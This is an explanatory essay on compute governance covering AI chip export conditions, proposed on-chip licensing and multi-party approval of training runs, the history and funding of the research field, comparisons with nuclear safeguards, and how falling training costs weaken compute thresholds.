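The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed 50% of those to the United States. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips. The buyer must check the identity of anyone who will use them remotely, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that if the buyer sells AI services, the exporter must also verify the buyer's commitment not to transfer model weights secretly.

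The laboratory can confirm what a chip is before it leaves the country, but compliance after that depends largely on the buyer. Under separate guidance from May 2025, a supplier may need a license if it has "knowledge" that a customer will use its chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Such knowledge may be hard to establish when the customer hides its purpose.

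In principle, a chip could enforce its own license. A security circuit would hold a digital certificate that a regulator periodically renews, and without renewal the chip would slow down or stop. One proposal would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Such a system could disable a smuggled chip even if nobody knew where it was. But anyone who gained control of the system could also disable legitimate data centers. Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* described Foster's 2025 plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A draft of the Chip Security Act was more cautious. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it prohibited features that disable chips without due process and postponed any throttling until after a feasibility study.

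Conditions on cloud access need no new hardware. A customer that wants a very large amount of compute would first have to show that it meets the conditions, for example by submitting an independent audit of its model. The cloud company could cut the customer off if it later stopped meeting them. Sastry and colleagues argue that the regulator should set the conditions, because a cloud company earns more by approving more customers. Strict conditions in one country may drive customers to cloud companies elsewhere, and conditions on cloud access do not affect developers that own their chips.

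Another proposal would let people buy powerful chips but stop them from combining the chips into a frontier training cluster. Each chip would exchange data at full speed with a small, preapproved group, but only slowly with other chips. One version limits exchanges outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second, while H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900. No chip has such a limit today, and nobody has worked out what limit would block frontier training without hindering scientific computing. Training methods that need less communication also make the idea less promising.

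The most drastic option is to require several parties to approve a very large training run. The developer would describe the run to a regulator, an independent auditor and perhaps an international body. Each would review the plan and add a digital signature, and the chips would start only after receiving every signature. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks, so that nobody can use them alone. Nobody has built a version for AI chips or decided what should happen if one party fails to respond.

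The parties would also need enough information to judge the risk without learning the developer's secrets. Requiring everyone's agreement would prevent any party from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also let any party block a useful run or demand favors in return for its signature. A majority vote would reduce this problem, but a coalition could then overrule everyone else.

### A large run on rented chips

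Suppose that a company plans the training run from the earlier calculation, with 10^26 operations on 43,000 H100s over 90 days, and rents the chips. At the price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, the bill would be about $520 million. (Their own figure of at least $100 million comes from a calculation for a model with a fifth as much training compute.)

If cloud companies have to report large jobs, the regulator learns before training starts who the customer is, what it says the job is for and how large the cluster is. A registry would confirm that the cloud company owns enough chips. The cluster performs about 1.1 × 10^24 operations a day, so after about nine days it passes 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. If the regulator has asked for a warning at half of 10^26, it gets one around day 45. If the customer splits the work between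 several cloud companies, each sees only its own part, and the regulator has to add up their reports. The regulator still needs tests of the model itself to find out what it will be able to do once training is finished.

The regulator's ability to redirect compute depends on its control over supply. With a compute reserve, it could release only 21,500 of the chips, so the run would take 180 days instead of 90. Or it could set aside a tenth of the chip-hours for teams working on defenses against the model's likely misuse, giving them 4,300 chips for three months. Without a reserve or a legal right to priority, a government would have to pay like any other customer to use those chips for something else.

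The regulator could keep the run from starting by forbidding the cloud company to provide the chips until the developer submitted an audit. It could also order the cloud company to end the run on day 45, if the law allowed it. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If the developer had a copy and found enough chips in another country, it could resume there with only half the work left. An order to stop would therefore also have to cover the saved copies.

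If the training run finishes, the company can operate the model on far fewer chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing compute thresholds impose no duties based on inference. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 mechanisms that could govern models in use. But they work mainly when the company operating the model cooperates, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a capable government determined to evade them.

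### The costs of watching and stopping

Visibility is usually considered the least burdensome function because it relies heavily on records companies already keep and many of its mistakes are easy to correct. A company has to explain itself if a regulator mistakes its weather simulation for AI training, but if the regulator shuts the cluster down by mistake, everyone who depends on it loses service, which could be dangerous as well as expensive. Allocation can cost far more public money than visibility, but a subsidy leaves other users free to buy their own compute.

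Enforcement is the easiest function to abuse because the same tool can stop both dangerous and legitimate work. A government that can switch off a terrorist group's chips can also switch off those of a political opponent or a rival country, and hackers might learn to use the switch too. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote switches because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would control them. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has no power to shut down a reactor remotely.

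Visibility has its own risks, including to privacy, and Sastry and colleagues warn against taking either function to extremes. A regulator cannot take back leaked information the way it can withdraw a bad order. A later, less scrupulous government could also use a chip registry created for inspections to identify which data centers to shut down. The paper therefore recommends that governments review their controls at least once a year and use them only against harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. Fines and lawsuits can deal with most other harms.

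## How did compute governance become a field of research?

Compute governance became a recognizable field between about 2018 and 2024. A small number of researchers built it, most of them at a handful of organizations, and several later helped write US chip policy. One philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work, so critics have asked whose priorities the field reflects.

### Measuring compute

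In March 2018, most writing on the social effects of AI mentioned hardware only to note that more of it was available. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this overlooked a way to govern AI. Chip production is more centralized than software or data production and easier to monitor, so hardware gives governments "one tangible point of control." Hwang expected governments to use export controls and industrial policy, and expected AI hardware to become a flashpoint between the United States and China. Sastry and colleagues credit the paper as among the first to highlight compute's role in governing AI.

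Hwang also anticipated an objection that researchers still debate. Methods that learn from fewer examples might reduce the need for compute, and fear of losing access to chips might push people to develop such methods.

Hwang's argument was mostly qualitative, but two months later OpenAI published measurements in *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018). Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000 times larger, whereas doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in chips, would have made it only 7 times larger.

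"AI and Compute" (2018) estimated the computation used to train AI models from their designs when possible, and otherwise from the hardware. The two methods gave similar results, about 4.7 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^17 operations, for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system trained on two graphics cards in less than a week. (A run of 10^26 operations is about 200 million times larger.) The paper recommended more funding for academic research but did not propose any control over chips.

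Over the longer run, training compute grew more slowly than the 3.4-month doubling time implied. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems dating back to 1952 and found two separate trends after 2010. Training compute for ordinary systems doubled about every six months. In late 2015, large companies began training a few models with around 100 times as much compute, and the compute used for such models grew more slowly from that higher starting point. A single trend line fitted to both groups is too steep because it includes the one-time jump.

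The differences matter to anyone setting a compute threshold. If a government sets one at ten times the largest existing run, the last column shows how long developers will take to reach it.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 11 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 months |
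| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times | 33 months |

The last row is the least certain. It is based on only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge choosing them by intuition and justifying the choice afterwards. Sevilla and several coauthors founded Epoch AI in 2022 and have kept extending the data since.

### From measurement to export controls

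Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. Its researchers turned the general idea of controlling hardware into an argument for a specific policy.

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) that a country unable to buy the newest chips would find it too expensive to make do with more old ones. Older AI chips use far more electricity for the same work, which makes them at least ten times as expensive to use overall, and general-purpose processors can be even worse. An AI chip that is a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor is ahead by the equivalent of 26 years of normal progress in chips. They concluded that nobody could realistically stay at the frontier of AI without the latest chips, and that export controls could work because the United States and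 a few allies controlled the supply. They also warned that China's efforts to build its own chip industry could end this advantage.

Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020) sums up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the field into these three parts, and Buchanan explained the division to security policymakers. An article in *Foreign Affairs* the same summer urged them to pay less attention to data and more to compute.

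The following year, several of these researchers entered government. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls a small group at the Biden White House that was already convinced that compute was important: Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and Buchanan himself. Khan and Chhabra had both written for CSET. McGuire similarly recalls in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the group expected AI to become much more powerful as developers added compute.

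They could not yet prove this. Buchanan's main evidence was the 2020 research on scaling laws and the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. But the group persuaded senior officials, and the first controls on AI chips came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. According to Buchanan, the government justified the controls by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, an argument that did not require anyone to believe that very powerful AI was coming. Members of the group had already written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, but getting agencies to agree on rules was harder and took most of two years.

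Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based in Oxford, were interested in a wider range of policies. In *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, Anderljung and Carlier (2021) suggested studying whether governments should buy compute for academics and what cloud companies should know about their customers. Markus Anderljung, who wrote the part on compute, was wary of export controls and thought the United States should use its hold over chips sparingly, because most of the benefit came from keeping the United States and China dependent on each other and from being able to see where the chips went. Anderljung predicted that US policymakers would probably find restraint difficult and would force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry. The United States announced its export controls 16 months later.

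In October 2021, Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, set out a research agenda that treated compute governance as a subject in its own right. He called for hardware experts and economists to work on it and for better data, since developers rarely published how much compute they had used. Heim helped build the dataset with Sevilla and later led GovAI's work on compute. By July 2022, the field had its own online reference entry, the EA Forum's *Compute governance*.

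### From exports to verification

Export controls do not show what anyone does with chips already in a country. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. A snapshot would not show how much compute the training had used, so developers would also keep records proving how they produced the weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

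Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If snapshots from any of those chips would expose the run, an inspector who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99^300). The chance falls to about 3% if the run uses only 100 chips, and to zero if the chips are unregistered. A system like this therefore suits rules about very large runs, and Shavit deliberately left consumer devices out of it. The paper also divided verification into narrower engineering problems, some of them unsolved.

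By 2024 the field had separate literatures on measurement, exports and verification. Sastry and colleagues brought them together, connecting the properties that make compute governable to the things governments might do with it, and devoted a long section to the risks. The paper's list of coauthors also shows how small the field was. Girish Sastry had worked on the 2019 update to *AI and compute*, Heim and Anderljung were among the main contributors, and Anderljung had recommended contacting two other coauthors, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, in 2021. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on deep learning, which needs more compute than many other kinds of AI, biases their paper by making compute look more important.

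Engineers have since examined the proposals more closely. Samar Ansari complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote nearly all of the earlier work. They often proposed devices such as on-chip meters without asking whether anyone could build them, how long that would take, or what kind of cheating the devices would have to withstand.

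Most recently, researchers have changed what they measure. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute behind a single model because they thought it was the best guide to how powerful the leading models were. Legal thresholds also count compute per model, so they largely miss the experiments that take up much of a developer's compute. Epoch AI now estimates how the largest developers divide their compute between R&D and serving customers. A government that knew this division could, in principle, limit research without limiting service to customers, which matters for the 2026 proposals to slow frontier development.

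### Who paid for the research

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy granted CSET $55 million before its launch and another $42 million in 2021, almost all of the center's funding. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government, to study risks from advanced AI. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, including one in 2020 for the work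 of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. It funded Sevilla during the work on the 2022 dataset and has given grants to GovAI and Epoch AI.

A newer organization, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), studies how well China can make its own AI chips. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* came with questions for a public forecasting site so that outsiders could predict China's progress.

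People moved between these organizations and the government. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, then oversaw technology and national security policy at the White House, and then became head of RAND. Heim moved from GovAI to RAND.

### The criticism of the network

Politico's main concern was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on policies that their funder cared about.

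The funder also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of the funder's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cowrote *AI and compute* while at OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy replied that neither it nor its grantees were motivated by profit, that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and that many grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and CSET said funders had no influence over their findings. Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their views or send them to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its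 interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said fellows did not need to hold any particular worldview.

Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, called the network's influence covert. That seems too strong, since Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, argued more modestly that the arrangement could hide where the money originally came from, and that Horizon should disclose it fully.

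A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, connects the criticism to chips. It reported that two Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the agency that administers them. A third fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it. Horizon said the host offices decide what fellows work on, and a person close to the institute said some fellows are skeptical of export controls.

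CSET's history is better evidence of influence than these placements. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the center's funding, its researchers argued for chip controls in 2020, and some of them helped introduce the controls two years later. This does not show that the funding determined their conclusions. Anderljung, at another organization with the same funder, advised using such controls sparingly. But both sides started out believing that compute was a promising way to govern AI, and a funder can influence which questions researchers study without dictating their answers.

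Supporters and critics largely agree that the network became so influential because Congress and the agencies had too few people who understood the technology. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them.

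## Are AI chips like uranium?

Many proposals for governing compute borrow from the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that academics, companies, governments and the UN Secretary-General called for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023, a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors.

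In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues compare AI development to uranium production. Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that both reactors and bombs rely on. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can go into a weapon. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor their steps.

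According to the same appendix, an AI chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning device that separates the forms of uranium, than like uranium itself. Chips and centrifuges are both machines that process a material, which for chips is data. A data center is therefore more like an enrichment plant.

This matters because an inspector who counts centrifuges can work out how fast a country could make bomb material, but not how much it has made. Nuclear analysts use *breakout time* to mean the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for chips is the time a cluster needs to perform a given number of operations. The cluster of 43,000 H100s from the earlier calculation needs 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a cluster ten times as large needs nine.

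### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how these checks, known as *safeguards*, work. Each country declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium in them. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the stored material.

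A country could cheat by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from many. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of a large number of containers and precise measurements of a random sample.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material is enough to worry about. The IAEA calls this amount a *significant quantity* and bases it on an estimate of what one nuclear weapon requires. The threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics think these figures are too high by a factor of two to eight. For the most sensitive material, inspectors aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. If the agency finds a serious problem, it reports to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

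Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed. Iraq came close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, and the world found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, that let inspectors visit nearly any location in a country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

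### A significant quantity of compute

Compute has no agreed significant quantity. To set one, governments would have to decide how many missing chips would be enough to train a dangerous model before anyone could intervene. If a dangerous model took 10^26 operations and governments needed 90 days to react, the significant quantity would be 43,000 H100s.

Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep the same figures for decades. The equivalent figure for AI chips falls whenever chips get faster or developers find methods that need fewer operations.

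Suppose better methods each year halve the number of operations needed, and chip speed doubles every two years. After two years, developers need a quarter of the operations and each chip works twice as fast, so the significant quantity falls to an eighth, or about 5,400 chips. After four years it is about 670. If uranium behaved this way, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would shrink to about 3 kilograms after two years and about 400 grams after four.

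For registered chips, inspectors could probably keep up by checking a random sample, as Shavit proposes. If a country has a million registered chips, an inspector has to ask to see about 70 of them for a 95% chance of noticing that 43,000 are missing. The sample rises to about 550 for 5,400 missing chips and about 4,500 for 670, which is tedious but possible. Finding 670 chips that nobody ever registered would be much harder.

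The smallest quantity of chips a government needs to track also depends on the danger it wants to prevent. A few dozen chips can run a copy of a finished frontier model, so a government worried about stolen models would have to track quantities that small.

### Comparing the two

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | Power companies, fuel plants, laboratories | Businesses and researchers in almost every field |
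| Lifetime | Effectively unlimited | A few years before newer chips outclass them |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Easy for anyone who has the weights |
| What an inspection reveals | The type and amount of material | Which chips are present, but not what they have done |
| Ownership | Governments at first, later private companies too | Mainly private companies |
| Reward for restraint | Access to civilian nuclear technology | Nothing agreed |

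The short life of chips helps regulators in some ways. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so governments have to guard old stocks indefinitely. But chip owners replace their hardware often, so governments regularly get a chance to introduce new security features.

The biggest problem with the analogy is that AI models can be copied. Sastry and colleagues point out that information about bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. Someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product and can skip the training.

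Inspecting a chip also reveals less than inspecting nuclear material. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find later, and radiation helps customs officers detect smuggled material. A chip that trained a banned model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, but no comparable test reliably predicts whether an AI system will cause harm.

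Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while companies lead the development of AI. But the IAEA now inspects many privately owned power plants. Governments feared that its inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but in 1998 the agency reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

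The NPT also depends on a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and the recognized nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent of the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programs. The nuclear distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. The same AI model may help one person design a drug and another design a weapon. Governments could offer other countries online access to models if they agree not to train their own, but those countries would then depend on a foreign company that could cut them off.

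### The case for the analogy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their aim is narrower than the NPT's. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

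One plan would use export licenses to build something like a chip registry. Tamper-evident cameras in data centers would help officers confirm that declared chips were still there. If an owner reported a chip as broken or obsolete, inspectors would verify its disposal so that nobody could secretly resell it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95% between compute and benchmark performance. This is good reason to expect that a group with few chips cannot train a leading model, but the group could still steal one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want developers to protect their weights from terrorists and insiders, though they consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies.

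They also think rivals could cooperate on this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. China and the United States might have the same reason to track their chips.

Baker's argument is narrower and concerns only whether governments could verify rules on very large training runs. Governments have already accepted inspections of very sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and a later treaty let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022, less than a third of the rental bill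 for the training run in the earlier example.

The chip supply chain is also easier to watch than the nuclear one. Each item on nuclear exporters' control list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines.

Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing their owners' secrets, and on governments setting up at least a limited inspection system early on. Governments agreed to nuclear inspections after seeing what atomic bombs did to two cities, but many of the dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote.

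### The case against

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET reject the comparison. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have taken advanced chips to China and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. They add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

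Smuggling alone is weak evidence against the analogy. North Korea built up its nuclear program partly through illegal networks, yet nuclear controls still kept proliferation rare. A stronger objection is that AI's value increases gradually. The IAEA can define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material because a bomb requires a certain amount, but AI capability has no similar natural threshold. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. That would make AI more like the bomb, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

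Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as "essentially an export cartel" that works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They would rather rely on standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that governments, not the IAEA, apply export controls, sometimes coordinating through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An agency could therefore inspect data centers even if no country restricted chip sales.

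The nuclear control system may also deserve less credit than it gets for limiting the spread of weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine countries have nuclear weapons because the vast majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building them. Most governments seem very unlikely to decide that they do not want advanced AI.

### The Baruch Plan

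The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. In March 1946, a group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, the group thought inspections would not be enough, so it proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The agency's plants would be spread across several countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. National power stations would receive "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Experts at the time believed such fuel was possible, but it is not. Treaties that depend on tamper-proof chips run a similar risk, because nobody has built such chips yet.

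Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. It would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and punished violators swiftly. It would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while requiring the United States to give up little in the early stages. The Soviet Union proposed that disarmament come first, with countries destroying all atomic weapons within three months and punishing violations under their own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

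Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, partly because of two structural problems. Any agreement has to proceed in stages, and each stage favors one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed the Soviet Union to military risks.

An agreement on chips would face both problems. If it began with a full list of data centers, China would have to reveal how far behind it was before the United States gave up anything. If it began with a halt to frontier training, the United States would risk its lead before it knew what China had. A list of data centers would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. Inspection methods that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else would reduce the danger from inspections, but the two sides would still have to agree on who goes first.

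This is only one case, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Still, the United States proposed giving up its atomic monopoly, on its own terms, less than a year after Hiroshima, which shows that radical proposals can quickly become official policy when people are frightened enough.

### Which lessons transfer

The growth of nuclear inspections is a useful model for inspecting compute. The IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They later extended to all declared nuclear material in a country, and then to undeclared sites after inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program. An agency for compute could start with the largest declared data centers, but it should look for undeclared ones from the beginning and arrange for intelligence agencies to share what they know.

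An agency that monitors AI chips would also need the power to change its methods without a new treaty. The IAEA could introduce some new inspection techniques by majority vote, but each country had to ratify its own Additional Protocol, and many still have not. This flexibility matters more for chips than for uranium, because the agency would have to keep lowering the number of chips it looks for.

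The NPT does not require the recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections, but they offered their commercial plants for inspection to reassure countries that feared a competitive disadvantage. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so other countries would probably reject AI inspections as unfair if the United States exempted its own data centers.

Compute governance cannot develop as slowly as nuclear safeguards did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. If a compute agency took as long to learn how to find secret sites, it might by then be looking for clusters of only a few hundred chips. Governments also cannot learn from nuclear safeguards how to contain a model after someone has published its weights, because accounting for chips will not get the copies back.

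## Does control weaken as AI gets cheaper to build?

Inspections and legal thresholds are based on amounts of compute, but governments mostly worry about what a model can do, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Two trends make it cheaper to match last year's models. *Algorithmic progress* means that better methods and data achieve the same result with fewer operations, and cheaper hardware means that each operation costs less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the two together cut the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

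### How fast do costs fall?

Hardware prices are the easier trend to measure. Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. But performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

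Researchers have to estimate algorithmic progress from finished models. One method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measures how fast the compute needed fell. Another fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. Both methods lack data, and comparing a single pair of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that were a normal month's progress, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

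Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it falls about threefold a year, and a later calculation with updated data gave an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models that took different tests on a single scale, estimated about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* averaged the trends at several capability levels, with weights chosen by judgment.

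Anson Ho, who worked on some of these estimates, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes the later stages of training, when models learn to reason through problems. Most estimates capture those stages poorly.

### A $100 million model three years later

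Suppose the compute required for a capability falls threefold a year and the price per operation falls 1.4-fold. The cost then falls 4.2-fold a year, or about 74-fold in three years, so a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.35 million. Over the same three years, a training run of 10^26 operations would shrink 27-fold, to about 4 × 10^24. It would take about 1,600 H100s for 90 days, drawing 2 megawatts, instead of 43,000 H100s for the same period.

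These rates are illustrative. The table assumes hardware prices fall 1.4-fold a year and varies the rate of algorithmic progress. The two lowest rates come from studies discussed below.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Source of the rate | $100 million capability after three years | 10^26 run after three years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | $9.4 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
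| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | $3.9 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,600 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | $1.35 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,600 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | $170,000 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 200 |
| 10-fold | Ho | $36,000 | 10^23 | 43 |

The hardware rate matters much less than the rate of algorithmic progress. Across Epoch AI's interval, the cost in the threefold row stays between $0.8 million and $1.5 million. But going from threefold to tenfold algorithmic progress reduces the hardware needed from a small data center to half a dozen servers. At MIRI's rate, the capability would cost about $170, which suggests that such a rate cannot last for three years.

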